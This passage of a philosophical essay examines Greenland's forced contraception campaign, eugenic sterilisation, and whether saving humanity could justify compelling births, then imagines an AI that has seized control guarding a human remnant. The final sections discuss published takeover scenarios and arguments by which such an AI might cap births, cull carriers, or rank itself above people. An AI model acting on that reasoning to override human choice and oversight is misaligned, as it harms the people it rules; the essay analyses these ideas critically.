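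The next day Greenland's government published two reports by experts it had asked whether the campaign violated human rights or amounted to genocide. The four experts had split into pairs and written separately. Nielsen also promised a reconciliation commission, which he said should establish the truth without assigning blame, and Frederiksen said she would work with Greenland on it. *Greenland to open truth commission over forced contraception scheme* quotes Henriette Berthelsen, one of the victims, who had long called for such a commission but objected that none of the appointed experts was a Greenlandic Inuk. "It's my body, my life, and my right to self-determination," she said.

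In June, Rigsombudsmanden's *Orientering nr 12 2026* (2026), a bulletin from Denmark's high commissioner in Greenland, described plans for a team to travel to towns and settlements to support women whom the case had distressed again. The first tour was due to start in late September 2026, with two more in 2027.

### Preventing births and the Genocide Convention

Article II of the 1948 UN Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". One of these acts, listed in Article II(d), is "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". According to ICTJ's *Reports Split Over Whether Forced Contraception of Greenlandic Women and Girls Constituted* (2026), Greenland's government told its experts to use the Convention's definition.

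Article II(d) therefore requires that whoever imposes the measure intends both to prevent births and to destroy the group or part of it. The words "as such" mean that the perpetrator must target people because they belong to the group. In 1998 the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda said that measures to prevent births could include sterilisation, forced birth control, separating the sexes and forbidding marriages. According to Lekvall, no international court has yet decided a case of genocide by forced birth control.

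All four experts agreed that giving women contraception without valid consent had violated their human rights. Jonas Christoffersen, a former head of the Danish Institute for Human Rights, and the psychologist Jensine Nedergaard found no evidence that any authority or health worker had intended to destroy the Greenlandic population. They also thought it impossible to establish how many women had been wronged. Greenland's government rejected their report, saying it did not meet recognised scientific standards, according to To Vima.

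Miriam Cullen, who teaches law in Copenhagen, wrote the other report with Dalee Sambo Dorough, an Alaskan lawyer who once chaired the Inuit Circumpolar Council. They did not conclude that genocide had occurred, because the contraception alone could not establish the necessary intent. But they thought a court might infer that intent after examining Denmark's other policies, such as the removal of Inuit children to Danish families. Forcibly transferring a group's children to another group is also one of the five acts listed in the Convention.

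Dorough and Cullen found it hard to imagine how anyone could try to substantially reduce the population of a single ethnic group without intending to destroy it in part. The charge of genocide depends largely on whether officials wanted to shrink the Greenlandic population or only slow its growth. Most of the evidence suggests they wanted to slow its growth, and the population grew from about 25,000 in 1953 to about 50,000 in 1980. This is the best argument against the charge.

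Lekvall rejects the assumption that a colonial power with benevolent motives cannot have committed genocide, and she is right, because motive is different from intent. A government that destroyed a people to save money, or because it believed their children would be happier as Danes, would still have intended to destroy them. But her argument doesn't show that Denmark had that intent, and she concludes only that the campaign may have been genocide.

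Dorough and Cullen also found reason to believe that Denmark had broken its duty under the Convention to prevent genocide. In their view, Denmark learned as early as 1969 of a serious risk that the programme amounted to preventing births within a group, and did not do everything in its power to stop it. A court may not uphold this finding, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, that a state breaches the duty only if genocide actually takes place.

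The Convention protects a group as a group. A holist can explain this by saying that a people has value beyond that of its members. An individualist can reply that members need their people in order to share a language and a way of life. On either view, concern for a whole can restrain those who have power over it. Critics of Callicott's land ethic feared that concern for a whole would instead justify sacrificing its members.

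The two effects could conflict in a human remnant of several peoples. If a guardian planned births by mean kinship, it would usually give the lowest priority to members of the largest of these peoples, because their genes would be the most common. Limiting that people's births would increase humanity's genetic variety, but it would also be a measure intended to prevent births within a group. The guardian could deny any intent to destroy the group, as Denmark's defenders do.

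The Convention would not protect everyone in the remnant, though. Humanity as a whole is not a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a guardian that chose people for sterilisation by lottery would not be targeting any group. Sterilising them would have to be wrong because of what it does to each person.

### Whether forced birth control treats people as animals

In *The Wrong of Eugenic Sterilization*, the philosopher Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc tries to explain that wrong. He mainly discusses the United States, where officials sterilised more than 60,000 people between 1907 and 1963, many of them poor, nonwhite or cognitively disabled. He argues that sterilising people without their consent treats them as nonhuman animals and conveys that they have the value of animals. In his view, this is part of what makes it seriously wrong, though a strong enough reason might still justify it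 in rare cases.

His argument starts from most people's view that an owner or a vet may sterilise an animal against its will for its own good, or to prevent it from having young it cannot care for. These reasons are far from enough to justify sterilising a person. Someone who sterilises a woman for those reasons therefore ignores her human capacities to value things and choose. A surgeon can do this without thinking of her as an animal, just as a speaker can use a racial slur without meaning to insult anyone.

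Tarasenko-Struc doesn't assume that animals matter less than people. He points out that students can insult a professor by treating her as a fellow student, although professors have no higher moral status than students.

He extends the argument to contraception without consent. The argument fits Greenland well, because the authorities claimed to be acting for the good of the women and their families, and chose a device that needed no cooperation from the women once it was in place. Wildlife managers vaccinate elephants from helicopters for much the same practical reason. Platou told Reuters that "we were treated like animals".

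He distinguishes this from treating people as objects, which means using them as tools for someone else's benefit and which he thinks is worse. Fitting women with coils to save money on housing would treat them as objects, and the Danish campaign probably did some of both.

Tarasenko-Struc rejects the view that forced sterilisation is wrong only because it causes harm. He imagines Maria, whose doctor sterilises her during a caesarean section. She never finds out, suffers no pain from it and wanted no more children, but her doctor has still wronged her. If she did find out and felt degraded, her distress would be a reaction to the wrong, so it could not be what made the sterilisation wrong. A defender of the harm account could reply that losing the ability to have children is a harm even if Maria never notices. That reply is reasonable, but it comes close to the view that the choice should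 have been hers.

On an autonomy account, the doctor wronged Maria by taking away her choice. Tarasenko-Struc agrees that forced sterilisation violates autonomy, but doubts that this fully explains the wrong. If the right to have children rests on how much people value having them, it gives little protection to someone who doesn't care about it. If it rests on control over one's body, sterilisation seems no different from an operation that secretly leaves someone unable to run marathons. He thinks having children is special because a parent connects her own life story with a new person's and helps to continue the story of humanity.

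Defenders of autonomy can accept that point and use it to argue that control over having children matters more than control over running because it shapes so much of a person's life. They can also make a more basic objection, that treating people as animals is degrading only if the treatment is unfit for people. Tarasenko-Struc's reason for thinking it unfit is that people can value and choose in ways animals cannot, which seems to be the same reason an autonomy account would give. His argument works better as an account of an additional wrong, the insult, which would explain why many victims feel degraded as well as injured. He claims to have found only part of the explanation.

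If the argument succeeds, defenders of the ordinary view can answer the parity argument by saying that the same procedure could be acceptable for an elephant and degrading for a person. Someone who thinks elephants have a right to breed would reject this contrast. Tarasenko-Struc also applies his argument to a fair lottery for sterilisation to curb overpopulation, and concludes that governments should first try milder measures, such as paying volunteers. A guardian could follow that advice and still resort to force if too few people volunteered.

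The choice between these accounts matters most if a guardian can act in secret. Suppose it added a harmless contraceptive to a remnant's drinking water and let people believe they were infertile by chance. Nobody would bleed, get an infection or feel humiliated, so on an account based on felt harm, the only objection would be the disappointment of people who wanted children. On the autonomy account, the guardian would wrong everyone by taking the decision from them, including those who wanted no children. Tarasenko-Struc would add that the guardian was managing people like a herd.

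## Whether the survival of humanity could justify compelling births

In Greenland, Danish officials limited births in a growing population. The guardian of a shrinking human remnant might instead want to force people to have children. Its reason would be weightier than the Danes', because humanity would end if people kept having too few. Philosophers have mostly asked when it is wrong to have children. The encyclopedia entry *Parenthood and Procreation* cites only two works on whether having them could be a duty.

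### Why humanity's survival might matter

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring humanity's survival. One is that people should bring about as many happy lives as possible. The other, which Frick defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He attributes this value to humanity's unique capacities, such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to make and enjoy art.

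These reasons differ in how they treat the number of people. If only the total number of happy lives mattered, it would make no difference whether many trillions of people lived all at once and then died out, or the same number lived over a far longer time. Frick wants to explain why humanity should last without implying that there should be more people at any one time. He argues that people can cherish, protect and respect something without wanting more instances of it.

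Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that someone who values the Great Sphinx can preserve it without building another, but humans die, so humanity lasts only if people keep having children. She compares humanity to a forest, which nobody can preserve without replacing the dead trees. Frick's argument therefore supports births, but only as many as humanity needs to continue. A guardian could not use it to demand growth once the population was large and varied enough to last.

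Frick cites Rolston's 1985 article *Duties to endangered species*, and both value something that outlasts its members but depends on them to continue. Rolston's reason for valuing it, that it is a living form developed over a long history, applies to a rare rhododendron as much as to humanity, while Frick stresses what humans in particular can do.

Rolston ranks the species above its members. *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)*, a teaching outline of his article, lists his examples of events that harm individuals but help their species, such as a fire that kills aspen trees and makes room for new ones. He thought that reproduction also benefits the species and not the individual. In a 1995 encyclopedia article, also called *Duties to endangered species*, he described each organism as a token of a type and called the type more important.

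By that reasoning, a woman who refused to have children would be failing her species. Rolston did not draw this conclusion. He allowed that other considerations can override a duty to a species, though his examples were pests and disease organisms. He also thought the language of rights was best suited to protecting persons. Frick's view gives individuals more weight from the start, because he wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state and sees no reason to ensure that it "grimly soldiers on".

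Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, doubt that a species has interests of its own that people ought to respect. They argue that any such interests would be in lasting long, being numerous and adapting easily, and that a species could do all three while many of its members lived badly. Such interests would also give the bacterium *E. coli* as strong a claim as *Homo sapiens*. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity itself needs more births. It is weaker against Frick, because something can have final value without having interests, as a painting might.

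### Survival as something people want

In his 1983 essay *On the Survival of Humankind*, the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson treated survival as an interest that people share, and denied that it could justify coercion. He had earlier written that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, someone who is never conceived loses nothing, so a couple who have no children do not wrong the children they might have had. People who want humanity to continue may have children themselves or try to persuade others, but may not force anyone.

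Even so, the end of humanity could be a serious loss to the people alive at the time. Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, describes the wellbeing of generation i as the sum of two parts:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here n is the number of generations that ever live. The private goods, p, are those a generation produces for itself. The shared goods, s, depend on later generations carrying on its projects, for instance by upholding its laws or continuing its research. The last generations lose much of s, so they have the strongest reason to want successors. But adding one more generation only passes the loss to people who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were wretched enough, it would have been better, from an impartial view, for the line to end before them.

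Handfield sees no value in a long history for its own sake. He imagines two histories of humanity with the same number of equally good lives. In one, a population the size of New York's lives for a short time, and in the other a population the size of Swindon's lasts far longer. He has no preference between them. Many readers will share this intuition but still feel that an early end to humanity would be terrible. He would explain that feeling by people's attachment to things they expect others to continue.

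He also shows that some arguments for conservation apply badly to people. One is that encounters with wild species can improve people's values, but people do not improve the values of wild species. Another appeals to humility, which might even favour human extinction because humans harm so many other species.

If Frick is right, the end of humanity would be bad even if the last people did not mind it. On Handfield's view, the guardian's main reason to prevent it would come from those people's own attachments, so the guardian would have to find out what they were attached to.

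### A hundred people and too few births

Suppose that 100 people remain, including 20 women who could have children. To keep the population steady, these women would need to have about 42 children, or slightly more than two each. Eight refuse to have any. The other 12 want 30 in all, so the next generation would be about 70 per cent of the size needed. If every generation did the same, after four generations, or roughly 120 years, only about five women would be able to have children. Inbreeding or bad luck could end the population sooner, since even a steady population of 100 would be close to the smallest that planners of generation ships consider possible.

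A guardian might argue for compulsion like this:

1. Humanity has value of its own, which its extinction would destroy.
2. The hundred therefore have a collective duty to have enough children to keep humanity going.
3. Too few of them are willing, so each person who can have children has a duty to have some.
4. When so much is at stake, others may enforce that duty.
5. The guardian may therefore compel the eight women who refuse.

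#### From value to duty

Someone can accept step 1 and reject step 2, because value doesn't always create a duty. A new symphony might be a great good, but no composer is obliged to write one. The philosopher Richard Kraut, however, defends a general obligation to keep people in existence for as long as the universe allows, because of the goods that human lives contain. *What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?* replies that this is at most a prima facie duty, one that stronger considerations can defeat, and that concern for people's welfare would sometimes defeat it.

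Gheaus (2015), in *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?*, makes a better argument for a collective duty. She argues that people together have a responsibility to have enough children to spare others great harm from depopulation. If nobody had children, the old, the ill and the disabled would eventually have no one to feed them or relieve their pain. An individualist can accept this argument, because the victims are people who will exist.

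But the argument weakens as the guardian becomes more capable. If machines could grow the food and nurse the old, the last of the hundred would not die of neglect, and Gheaus's argument would lose most of its force. The guardian would then have to rely on the value of humanity or on the attachments of the people who wanted it to continue.

#### From everyone's duty to one person's

A town may need a doctor without any particular resident having a duty to become one. Tim Meijers makes a similar point about births in *The Value in Procreation* (2020). He argues that people have a fundamental interest in there being enough children overall, because children will provide care, maintain just institutions and carry on projects that outlast a single life. He adds that these arguments concern only the total number of children and don't settle who should have them.

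In the case of the hundred, one more child from each of the 12 willing women would close the gap. That is a lot to ask, but the guardian could ask it and make it easier with good medical care and help at home. The women who refused might be said to benefit unfairly from the effort of those who agreed. Fairness gives them a reason to contribute something, but they could do so by teaching, growing food or helping to raise the children instead of by becoming pregnant.

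The duty would also fall much more heavily on women than on men. If a man refused to become a father, another man could take his place, with some loss of genetic variety, but only women can carry a pregnancy. A rule requiring everyone who could have children to share the burden would in practice compel women.

Step 3 is most plausible if there are no volunteers. Suppose only three women could still have children and all three refused. If the hundred had a collective duty, they could not fulfil it without these women. Someone who accepts step 2 might then conclude that the three were wrong to refuse.

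#### From duty to force

Even so, others have no right to enforce some duties. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the donation, and McFall died. A pregnancy takes far longer than a marrow donation and is usually more dangerous. McFall was also already alive and in need, unlike a child who has not been conceived.

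Military conscription is the best comparison for those who would compel births. Many states force people to risk their lives so that the nation can survive, and a soldier may lose more than a woman who has an unwanted child. Opponents of conscription can reject both practices. Those who accept conscription can reply that soldiers protect living people from attack, while the women would be protecting nobody. This reply works for Narveson, but it is harder to make for someone who agrees with Frick that humanity's survival is worth protecting in addition to the people alive now.

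Gheaus thinks it could be legitimate for a state to offer incentives for having and raising children and "maybe even coerce" people if they stopped doing so voluntarily. She accepts that coercion would involve a significant moral loss, but finds none of the arguments against enforcing a duty to have children decisive. Coercion could still be impermissible, though, because several weaker objections may together be enough to rule it out.

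A guardian might also point out that the right to have children has limits. Meijers defends only a limited and conditional right, and he denies that having children is itself a basic liberty like freedom of conscience. People need freedom of conscience to form any plan of life, whereas someone who can't have children loses only the plans that include them. This might seem to allow a guardian to compel births as well as prevent them.

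A reason for limiting births doesn't also justify compelling them, because the right to refuse to have children has a different basis from the right to have them. Meijers, who sets forced procreation aside, notes that enforcing a limit on births can violate bodily integrity even if nobody has a right to unlimited children. Forcing a woman to become pregnant violates it much more severely. A food shortage may therefore be a good reason to ask people to have fewer children, even if a shortage of people is not a good reason to make them have more. In 1967 the United Nations Secretary-General, U Thant, said that decisions about family size "must irrevocably rest with the family itself". This protects the family better than the woman, whose relatives might want her to have a child she doesn't want.

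### When the stakes are high enough

Some philosophers think rights can be overridden once the stakes pass some threshold. Nozick left room for this view, which is plausible when respecting one person's right would let a million others die. But the eight women would kill nobody by refusing to have children. Humanity would lose future people and, on Frick's view, something of value beyond them. Someone who thinks that loss worse than a million deaths will say the threshold has been passed, while Narveson would see little loss except the disappointment of the others. The threshold view therefore can't settle the case without an answer to the dispute about the value of humanity's survival.

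Timing is also a problem for the guardian, because compulsion would work best when it was hardest to justify. If the population shrank as slowly as in the example, people would have a century or more to change their minds, so compelling the first eight women could hardly be a last resort. By the time only five women were left, the danger would be much greater. But each would then have to bear more children, and the population would be so inbred and so vulnerable to accidents that it might die out anyway.

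Governments have tried milder compulsion than the guardian might use, with poor results. In 1966 Romania banned most abortions and made contraceptives hard to obtain to raise its birth rate. Births nearly doubled the following year, then fell back as women found ways around the law, and thousands of women died after illegal abortions. A guardian with complete surveillance could prevent such evasion. It might also prevent the deaths, but only by controlling women's bodies much more closely.

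### Whether compulsion would spoil what it saves

Frick's reason for preserving humanity may count against preserving it by force. If humanity matters partly because people can respond to moral reasons and direct their own lives, a guardian that made women bear children would damage some of what it valued. Finneron-Burns describes a "Hell on Earth" in which everyone lives wretchedly, and argues that humanity would have ended there even though the species survived. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so a high birth rate alone could not preserve it.

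A defender of compulsion can reasonably reply that forcing eight women to bear children would be a grave wrong, but would not turn the whole population into people without reason or culture. Societies that kept slaves also produced philosophy and music, and their descendants abolished slavery. If compulsion lasted for one generation and allowed thousands of free generations to follow, far more of what Frick values would exist than if humanity had ended.

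This reply treats self-direction as a quantity to increase over time. Frick, however, says that we can respond rightly to something's final value by cherishing or respecting it, without trying to produce as much of it as possible. A person who valued a friendship would not keep it alive by threatening the friend. If the value of humanity calls for the same kind of respect, a guardian has reason to help people who want children and not to force those who don't. Frick's argument doesn't require this reading, since protecting something is also a way of valuing it, but a defender of compulsion would need to explain why protection should come before respect.

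Rolston's holism also gives the guardian less support than his remarks about tokens suggest. He thought that zoos only "lock up a collection of individuals" and that people can truly preserve a species only in the habitat and the processes that formed it. Humans are a cultural species, and the life that formed them includes choosing partners and deciding whether to have children. By that standard, a guardian that bred the remnant would be keeping a collection of individuals, as a zoo does, without truly preserving the species.

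### Encouraging births among the Parsis

India has tried, without compulsion, to save the shrinking community of Parsis, Zoroastrians whose ancestors came from Persia more than a thousand years ago. The census counted nearly 115,000 Parsis in 1941 and about 57,000 in 2011. Many marry late or never, others emigrate, and those who have children tend to have few. The community is much larger than the hundred, and its disappearance would not end humanity, but some Parsis fear the loss of their people much as Frick fears the loss of humanity.

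In 2013 the Ministry of Minority Affairs launched Jiyo Parsi, which means "Live, Parsi". The scheme pays for fertility treatment, runs advertising and counselling, and helps poorer families with the cost of raising children and looking after elderly relatives. The government set aside 100 million rupees (about $1.6 million) at the start and budgeted 500 million for the five years to 2026. By 2024 officials credited it with more than 400 births.

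These births matter greatly to the parents, but at about 40 a year they have not stopped the decline. Parsi deaths have exceeded births by several hundred a year, and some of the children might have been born without the scheme. The results show only that this combination of money and advice was too weak to reverse a decline with several causes. A guardian would be wrong to cite them as proof that persuasion fails. Fertility treatment helps couples who already want a child, but it does not affect emigration or the number of people who stay single.

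Critics objected most to the advertising, which began in 2014. One advertisement told couples to be responsible and not use a condom that night, and another warned that a servant would inherit a childless Parsi's home. Parsis who had chosen to stay single or childless complained that the campaign was shaming them, and others called it sexist and snobbish. Nobody had to obey the advertisements, so they were far milder than what the guardian might do to the eight women. But in a remnant of 100 people, where everyone would know who had refused, the same message could be very hard to resist.

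Other critics say the scheme does not address a larger obstacle. By custom, the children of a Parsi man who marries outside the community can usually join it, but many priests and community leaders reject the children of a Parsi woman who does the same. Accepting those children might add more Parsis than the fertility clinics have. Some traditionalists would reply that this would not save the community, because they think descent through the father is part of what makes someone a Parsi.

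## An AI that guards a human remnant

An AI that had taken control of the world could enforce its decisions, whereas Indian officials could offer the Parsis only money and advice. People who write about AI have imagined this kind of guardian for a human remnant several times, mostly in arguments about whether anyone would survive a takeover. Their scenarios also suggest how it might treat the survivors.

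### Published scenarios

*If Anyone Builds It* compares people with parasites to argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still alter it. Given the means, many people would rather make screwworm flies lay their eggs in plants than let the larvae keep tunnelling through living animals. An AI might find some human states of mind just as repellent, and create a new breed of people who had no music or never felt lonely.

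In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated how an AI with a slight kindness towards weaker beings would treat them. Christiano thinks people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, as well as having tastes about what cows should be like. He thinks most people would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated it. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about a weaker being's preferences, and that helpers usually want to steer those they help. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply granting its wishes. He also worried that beings with inconsistent preferences might agree to each of a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. An AI guarding humans could get their consent to every measure this way without anyone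 having agreed to the overall result.

Another participant pointed out that people work hard to save endangered species while doing almost nothing to give individual animals what they want. The kindness Christiano describes would therefore restrain an AI guardian only if the AI cared about individual people. An AI that cared only about the species could be devoted to humanity and still ignore what everyone in it wanted.

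Also in 2023, James Miller, Olle Häggström and two others published an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) updated it and kept one of its main arguments, which is that an AI may later discover a use for people and would probably need more resources to recreate them than to keep them. One critic of the original replied that this might justify keeping only a small, genetically viable population, just as conserving three-toed sloths takes a few thousand of them, not a billion. The critic added that the people could live in a space habitat, where the AI could cut off life support if they caused trouble.

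The critic is right about that argument. If people matter only because they might turn out to be useful, a sample is enough, and frozen embryos might need even fewer resources. Chakrabarti's reason for keeping more people is that a few among billions produce extraordinary ideas and works, and the rest sustain the civilisation that makes this possible. But that reason still values most people as support for a few. The letter comes closer to recognising everyone's claims when it asks an AI that believes it shares human values to hold long discussions with a representative group of people before replacing humanity.

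### The two-level view

Besides species holism, individual rights and total welfare, a fourth way to judge what a guardian does to its people is the two-level view. Nozick called it "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Under this view, people should maximise the total happiness of all living beings, within strict limits, which he called side constraints, on what anyone may do to a human being. They may therefore sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than it loses, but they may not sacrifice a person, or may do so "only under far more stringent conditions", and never for the benefit of animals.

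The two-level view is a more precise version of the ordinary view that people may sacrifice animals but not one another. Nozick thought it too minimal, because it would allow people to use animals almost without limit if they always gained enormously from doing so. He also doubted that happiness is all that matters even in the treatment of animals.

### Ten thousand people and four proposals

Suppose that 10,000 people live in a territory that could feed 12,000 well or 20,000 poorly. Their guardian, an AI, makes four proposals:

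- It would cap births to hold the population at 10,000.
- It would choose a sperm or egg donor, by mean kinship, for everyone who wants a child.
- It would send away 300 people who carry heritable genetic edits and forbid them to have children with anyone who stays.
- It would kill 50 people who carry a lethal infection but have no symptoms.

| Proposal | Species holism | Rights | Total welfare | Two-level view, with people on the upper level |
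|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap births | Only to prevent a collapse | Only to protect others' food, and without bodily force | Only if extra people cost others more than they gain | As for rights, and never for the sake of animals |
| Assign donors | No, the gain is tiny | Only as an offer | Probably not | Only as an offer |
| Exclude edited people | Depends on what makes the species valuable | No | Only if the edits are dangerous enough | No, if the upper level includes all persons |
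| Kill carriers | Only if humanity might die out | Not while isolation is possible | If isolation is likely enough to fail | Only in an extreme emergency, if ever |

If the guardian put people on the lower level, the last column would match the one for total welfare.

#### The cap on births

A holist has little reason to want a cap at this size, since more people living in more places would make humanity safer. The main exception is a population that outgrows its food supply, because one bad harvest might then start a collapse. A defender of rights could accept a cap because people already alive have a claim to the food. She would insist that the guardian offer more land first, apply the limit equally and enforce it without touching anyone's body.

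A guardian that maximised total welfare might oppose the cap. If 12,000 people each had a wellbeing of 8 on some scale, the total would be 96,000. If 20,000 people lived on the same land at 5 each, the total would be 100,000, so the guardian would have a reason to prefer the larger population even though each person would be worse off. Maximising average welfare would avoid this, but Nozick pointed out that it would also permit someone to kill everyone else if doing so made him ecstatic.

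The guardian might instead want the spare land for wild animals. Under the two-level view, it could not force people to accept a population cap for that reason. Nozick found the view too strict in some cases, since causing one person slight discomfort might be justified if it saved 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. But being forbidden to have a child is much worse than slight discomfort.

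#### Assigned donors

Assigning donors would do almost nothing for the species if the remnant numbered 10,000 people. About 5,800 of them would be of reproductive age if the proportion matched Cameron Smith's plan for a generation ship. If the 10,000 were not closely related to begin with, inbreeding would take about 370 generations, or 11,000 years, to reach the level found in a child of first cousins, even if very unequal family sizes cut the effective population size to 2,900. Warning the few couples who were close relatives would achieve most of the health benefit of assigning donors, and other couples could have their own children.

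A guardian that maximised happiness might also select donors for cheerful, undemanding temperaments until nobody minded its rule. Nozick asked whether it would be all right to breed slaves who were contented with their lot, and thought such questions gave reason to doubt that felt happiness is all that matters. The guardian's population would score well on happiness, as would the people without loneliness in the published scenario.

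The guardian might reply that the children of assigned donors would have no grounds for complaint, since they would not otherwise exist. Nozick answered this argument with an example in which every couple may have only a fixed number of children. A couple who have reached the limit propose to have one more and kill it at age three, arguing that a short life is better than none. He held that once a person exists, she has claims even against those who created her in order to violate those claims.

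#### Excluding people with edited genes

Holists would disagree among themselves about the 300. If humanity's value lies in its biological lineage, a holist might want to keep the edits out. If it lies in what people can do, as Johann Frick thinks, the 300 share it fully, and the remnant would lose 3 per cent of its members and some of its rare genes by sending them away. On a rights view, they have done nothing to justify being separated from their families. On a total-welfare view, the guardian would have to weigh the misery of separation against the risk of a hidden fault in the edits, though it could often reduce that risk by testing.

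Exclusion could be most dangerous under a two-level view that reserved the higher level for the unedited species. Because of their ancestry, the 300 would spend the rest of their lives on the lower level, where the guardian could use them for others' benefit whenever the gain was large enough. For example, it might take the organs of one of them to save five people who had stayed.

#### Killing the carriers

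Suppose the infection would kill 3,000 people if the guardian did nothing. The other 7,000 would still be a viable population, so species holism would give the guardian no reason to kill the carriers. Any reason to kill them would have to be based on the interests of the people who would otherwise die. Holism would support killing the carriers only if the infection threatened to destroy the whole remnant and nothing else could stop it.

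Isolating the 50 carriers would save everyone if it worked, but 3,000 people would die if it failed. Killing the carriers would lead to fewer expected deaths whenever isolation had more than a 1 in 60 chance of failing, so a guardian that counted only deaths might kill them over a fairly small doubt that isolation would work.

Utilitarians usually reply that killing also spreads fear. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist; I'm just utilitarian* adds that people would trust one another less and find it harder to trade or form close relationships. In an epidemic, fear would also lead people to avoid tests. Nozick thought this reply left out the main objection. If killing someone painlessly and replacing her with an equally happy person leaves total welfare unchanged, a utilitarian has trouble explaining what people are afraid of.

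Most defenders of rights think people may defend themselves against someone who endangers them through no fault of her own. Nozick, for example, thought that such innocent threats needed principles of their own. But self-defence permits only necessary force, and killing a carrier is unnecessary if the guardian can isolate her.

### Callicott's rules for an agent that is not human

Callicott's reply to the charge of environmental fascism depends on the agent being human, because his first rule favours the agent's older and closer communities. For an AI, age and closeness might conflict. Its oldest community may be humanity, because people built it and it probably learned from their writing, but its closest might be other AIs.

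It is also unclear whether a guardian would share a community with people. Callicott, following Darwin, holds that morality began as the rules groups needed to hold together. Darwin observed that tribes condemned murder and robbery among their own members but felt no such horror at the same crimes against outsiders. Leopold thought every ethic rests on the individual's membership in a community of interdependent parts. A guardian that made its own power and repaired its own machines would not depend on anyone in the remnant. Darwin added that sympathy can spread from the tribe to the nation and then to all nations, but he was describing animals that already had social instincts.

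Callicott's second rule, which puts stronger interests first, gives the remnant some protection. If the AIs only wanted more computers, the remnant's interest in staying alive would come first. But if the remnant could build a rival that might destroy the AIs, the AIs' survival would also be at stake, and an AI that felt closer to its own kind could conclude that both rules favor the AIs.

When a person applies the first rule, it also gives individuals some protection against the interests of humanity as a whole. A woman whose brother carried the infection would begin with her duty to him. The guardian has no brother, so it could apply only the second rule, and a threat to the whole population would easily outweigh the infected man.

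Callicott looks to traditional American Indian peoples for respectful ways of killing fellow members of the biotic community. An AI that thought of people only as members of the biotic community could claim to cull them respectfully.

Callicott's best answer would be that an AI raised on human culture and living among people has joined their community, and that every human community condemns murder. He has already accepted a similar idea from the philosopher Mary Midgley, who argued that people and their domestic animals form a mixed community. But membership gives limited protection, since people neuter their dogs and put them down. A deeper problem is that Callicott bases morality on feelings such as sympathy and loyalty, so on his theory an AI that lacked them would have no reason to follow a community's rules.

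### Who stands on the upper level

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. They call the highest degree full moral status, and most people assume that humans have it.

Nozick wondered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* whether there might be another moral line above humans. He described three possible ranks of beings: those that may not be sacrificed for anyone, those that may be sacrificed only for beings of a higher rank, and those that may be sacrificed for others of the same or higher rank. Most people assume that humans belong to the first rank and animals to the third, but Nozick suggested that humans might belong to the second. A guardian that agreed could not justify killing the 50 carriers to save other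 people, but it could justify killing any of the 10,000 for the sake of a being it ranked above them, such as itself.

People would be no safer on the lower level. Nozick's best-known objection to utilitarianism is the utility monster, a being that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. An AI with intense enough experiences might be a utility monster, and by its own calculations it could then be right to use up all the people on the lower level.

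Defenders of the two-level view can reply that the upper level is a threshold. John Rawls illustrated the point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with a circle. All the points inside it are equally inside, however close they are to the edge. Nozick thought the important ability was shaping one's life by an overall plan. Most people can do that, and a guardian that plans better would not rank above them for it, just as a brilliant person has no stronger right to life than anyone else.

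The guardian might ask why the threshold should lie just below the abilities of most humans and not, say, at the ability to plan for a thousand years. The best answer is that these abilities let a person understand a plan and refuse to take part in it. Someone who can do that can demand a reason, and a guardian that overrides her refusal wrongs her, however much better it understands the plan. Anyone who proposes a second, higher threshold needs to show why her refusal should stop counting once a more intelligent being exists. This reasoning covers most of the 10,000, but not infants and some severely disabled people, who cannot yet or will never be able to refuse in this way.

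Appealing to species membership would cover them, but the appeal fails when the agent is not human. In a 1983 review of Regan's book, Nozick suggested that members of any species may give their fellows extra weight, and that being human might command special respect only from other humans. On that view, people may favour human infants, but an AI guardian would not have the same reason to do so and could favour AIs.

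The two-level view therefore protects every person only if people above its line keep their protection even when more advanced beings exist, and if something else protects the people below it. Otherwise it protects whichever beings are most advanced.

### Power that people cannot check

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would not be free even if a guardian dropped all four proposals. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow objects to being kept even by a kind owner. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other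 sees them.

In Sparrow's view, interference is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever is responsible. He accepts the common assumption that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI. A guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone would not make people free, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. People would have a strong incentive to please it, as cats and dogs please their owners, and could not look it in the eye as equals. He allows that people should perhaps accept this in some circumstances, but he regards the prospect as a threat.

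Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument also counts against God. A perfectly good, all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him. Anyone who would like such a God to exist should therefore reject some part of the argument. Luck rejects the idea that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent humanity that plans to attack every civilisation that might threaten its comforts. If its AI can never act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. An AI that can act against those interests stops the attack, and Luck considers this future better even though the AI dominates people.

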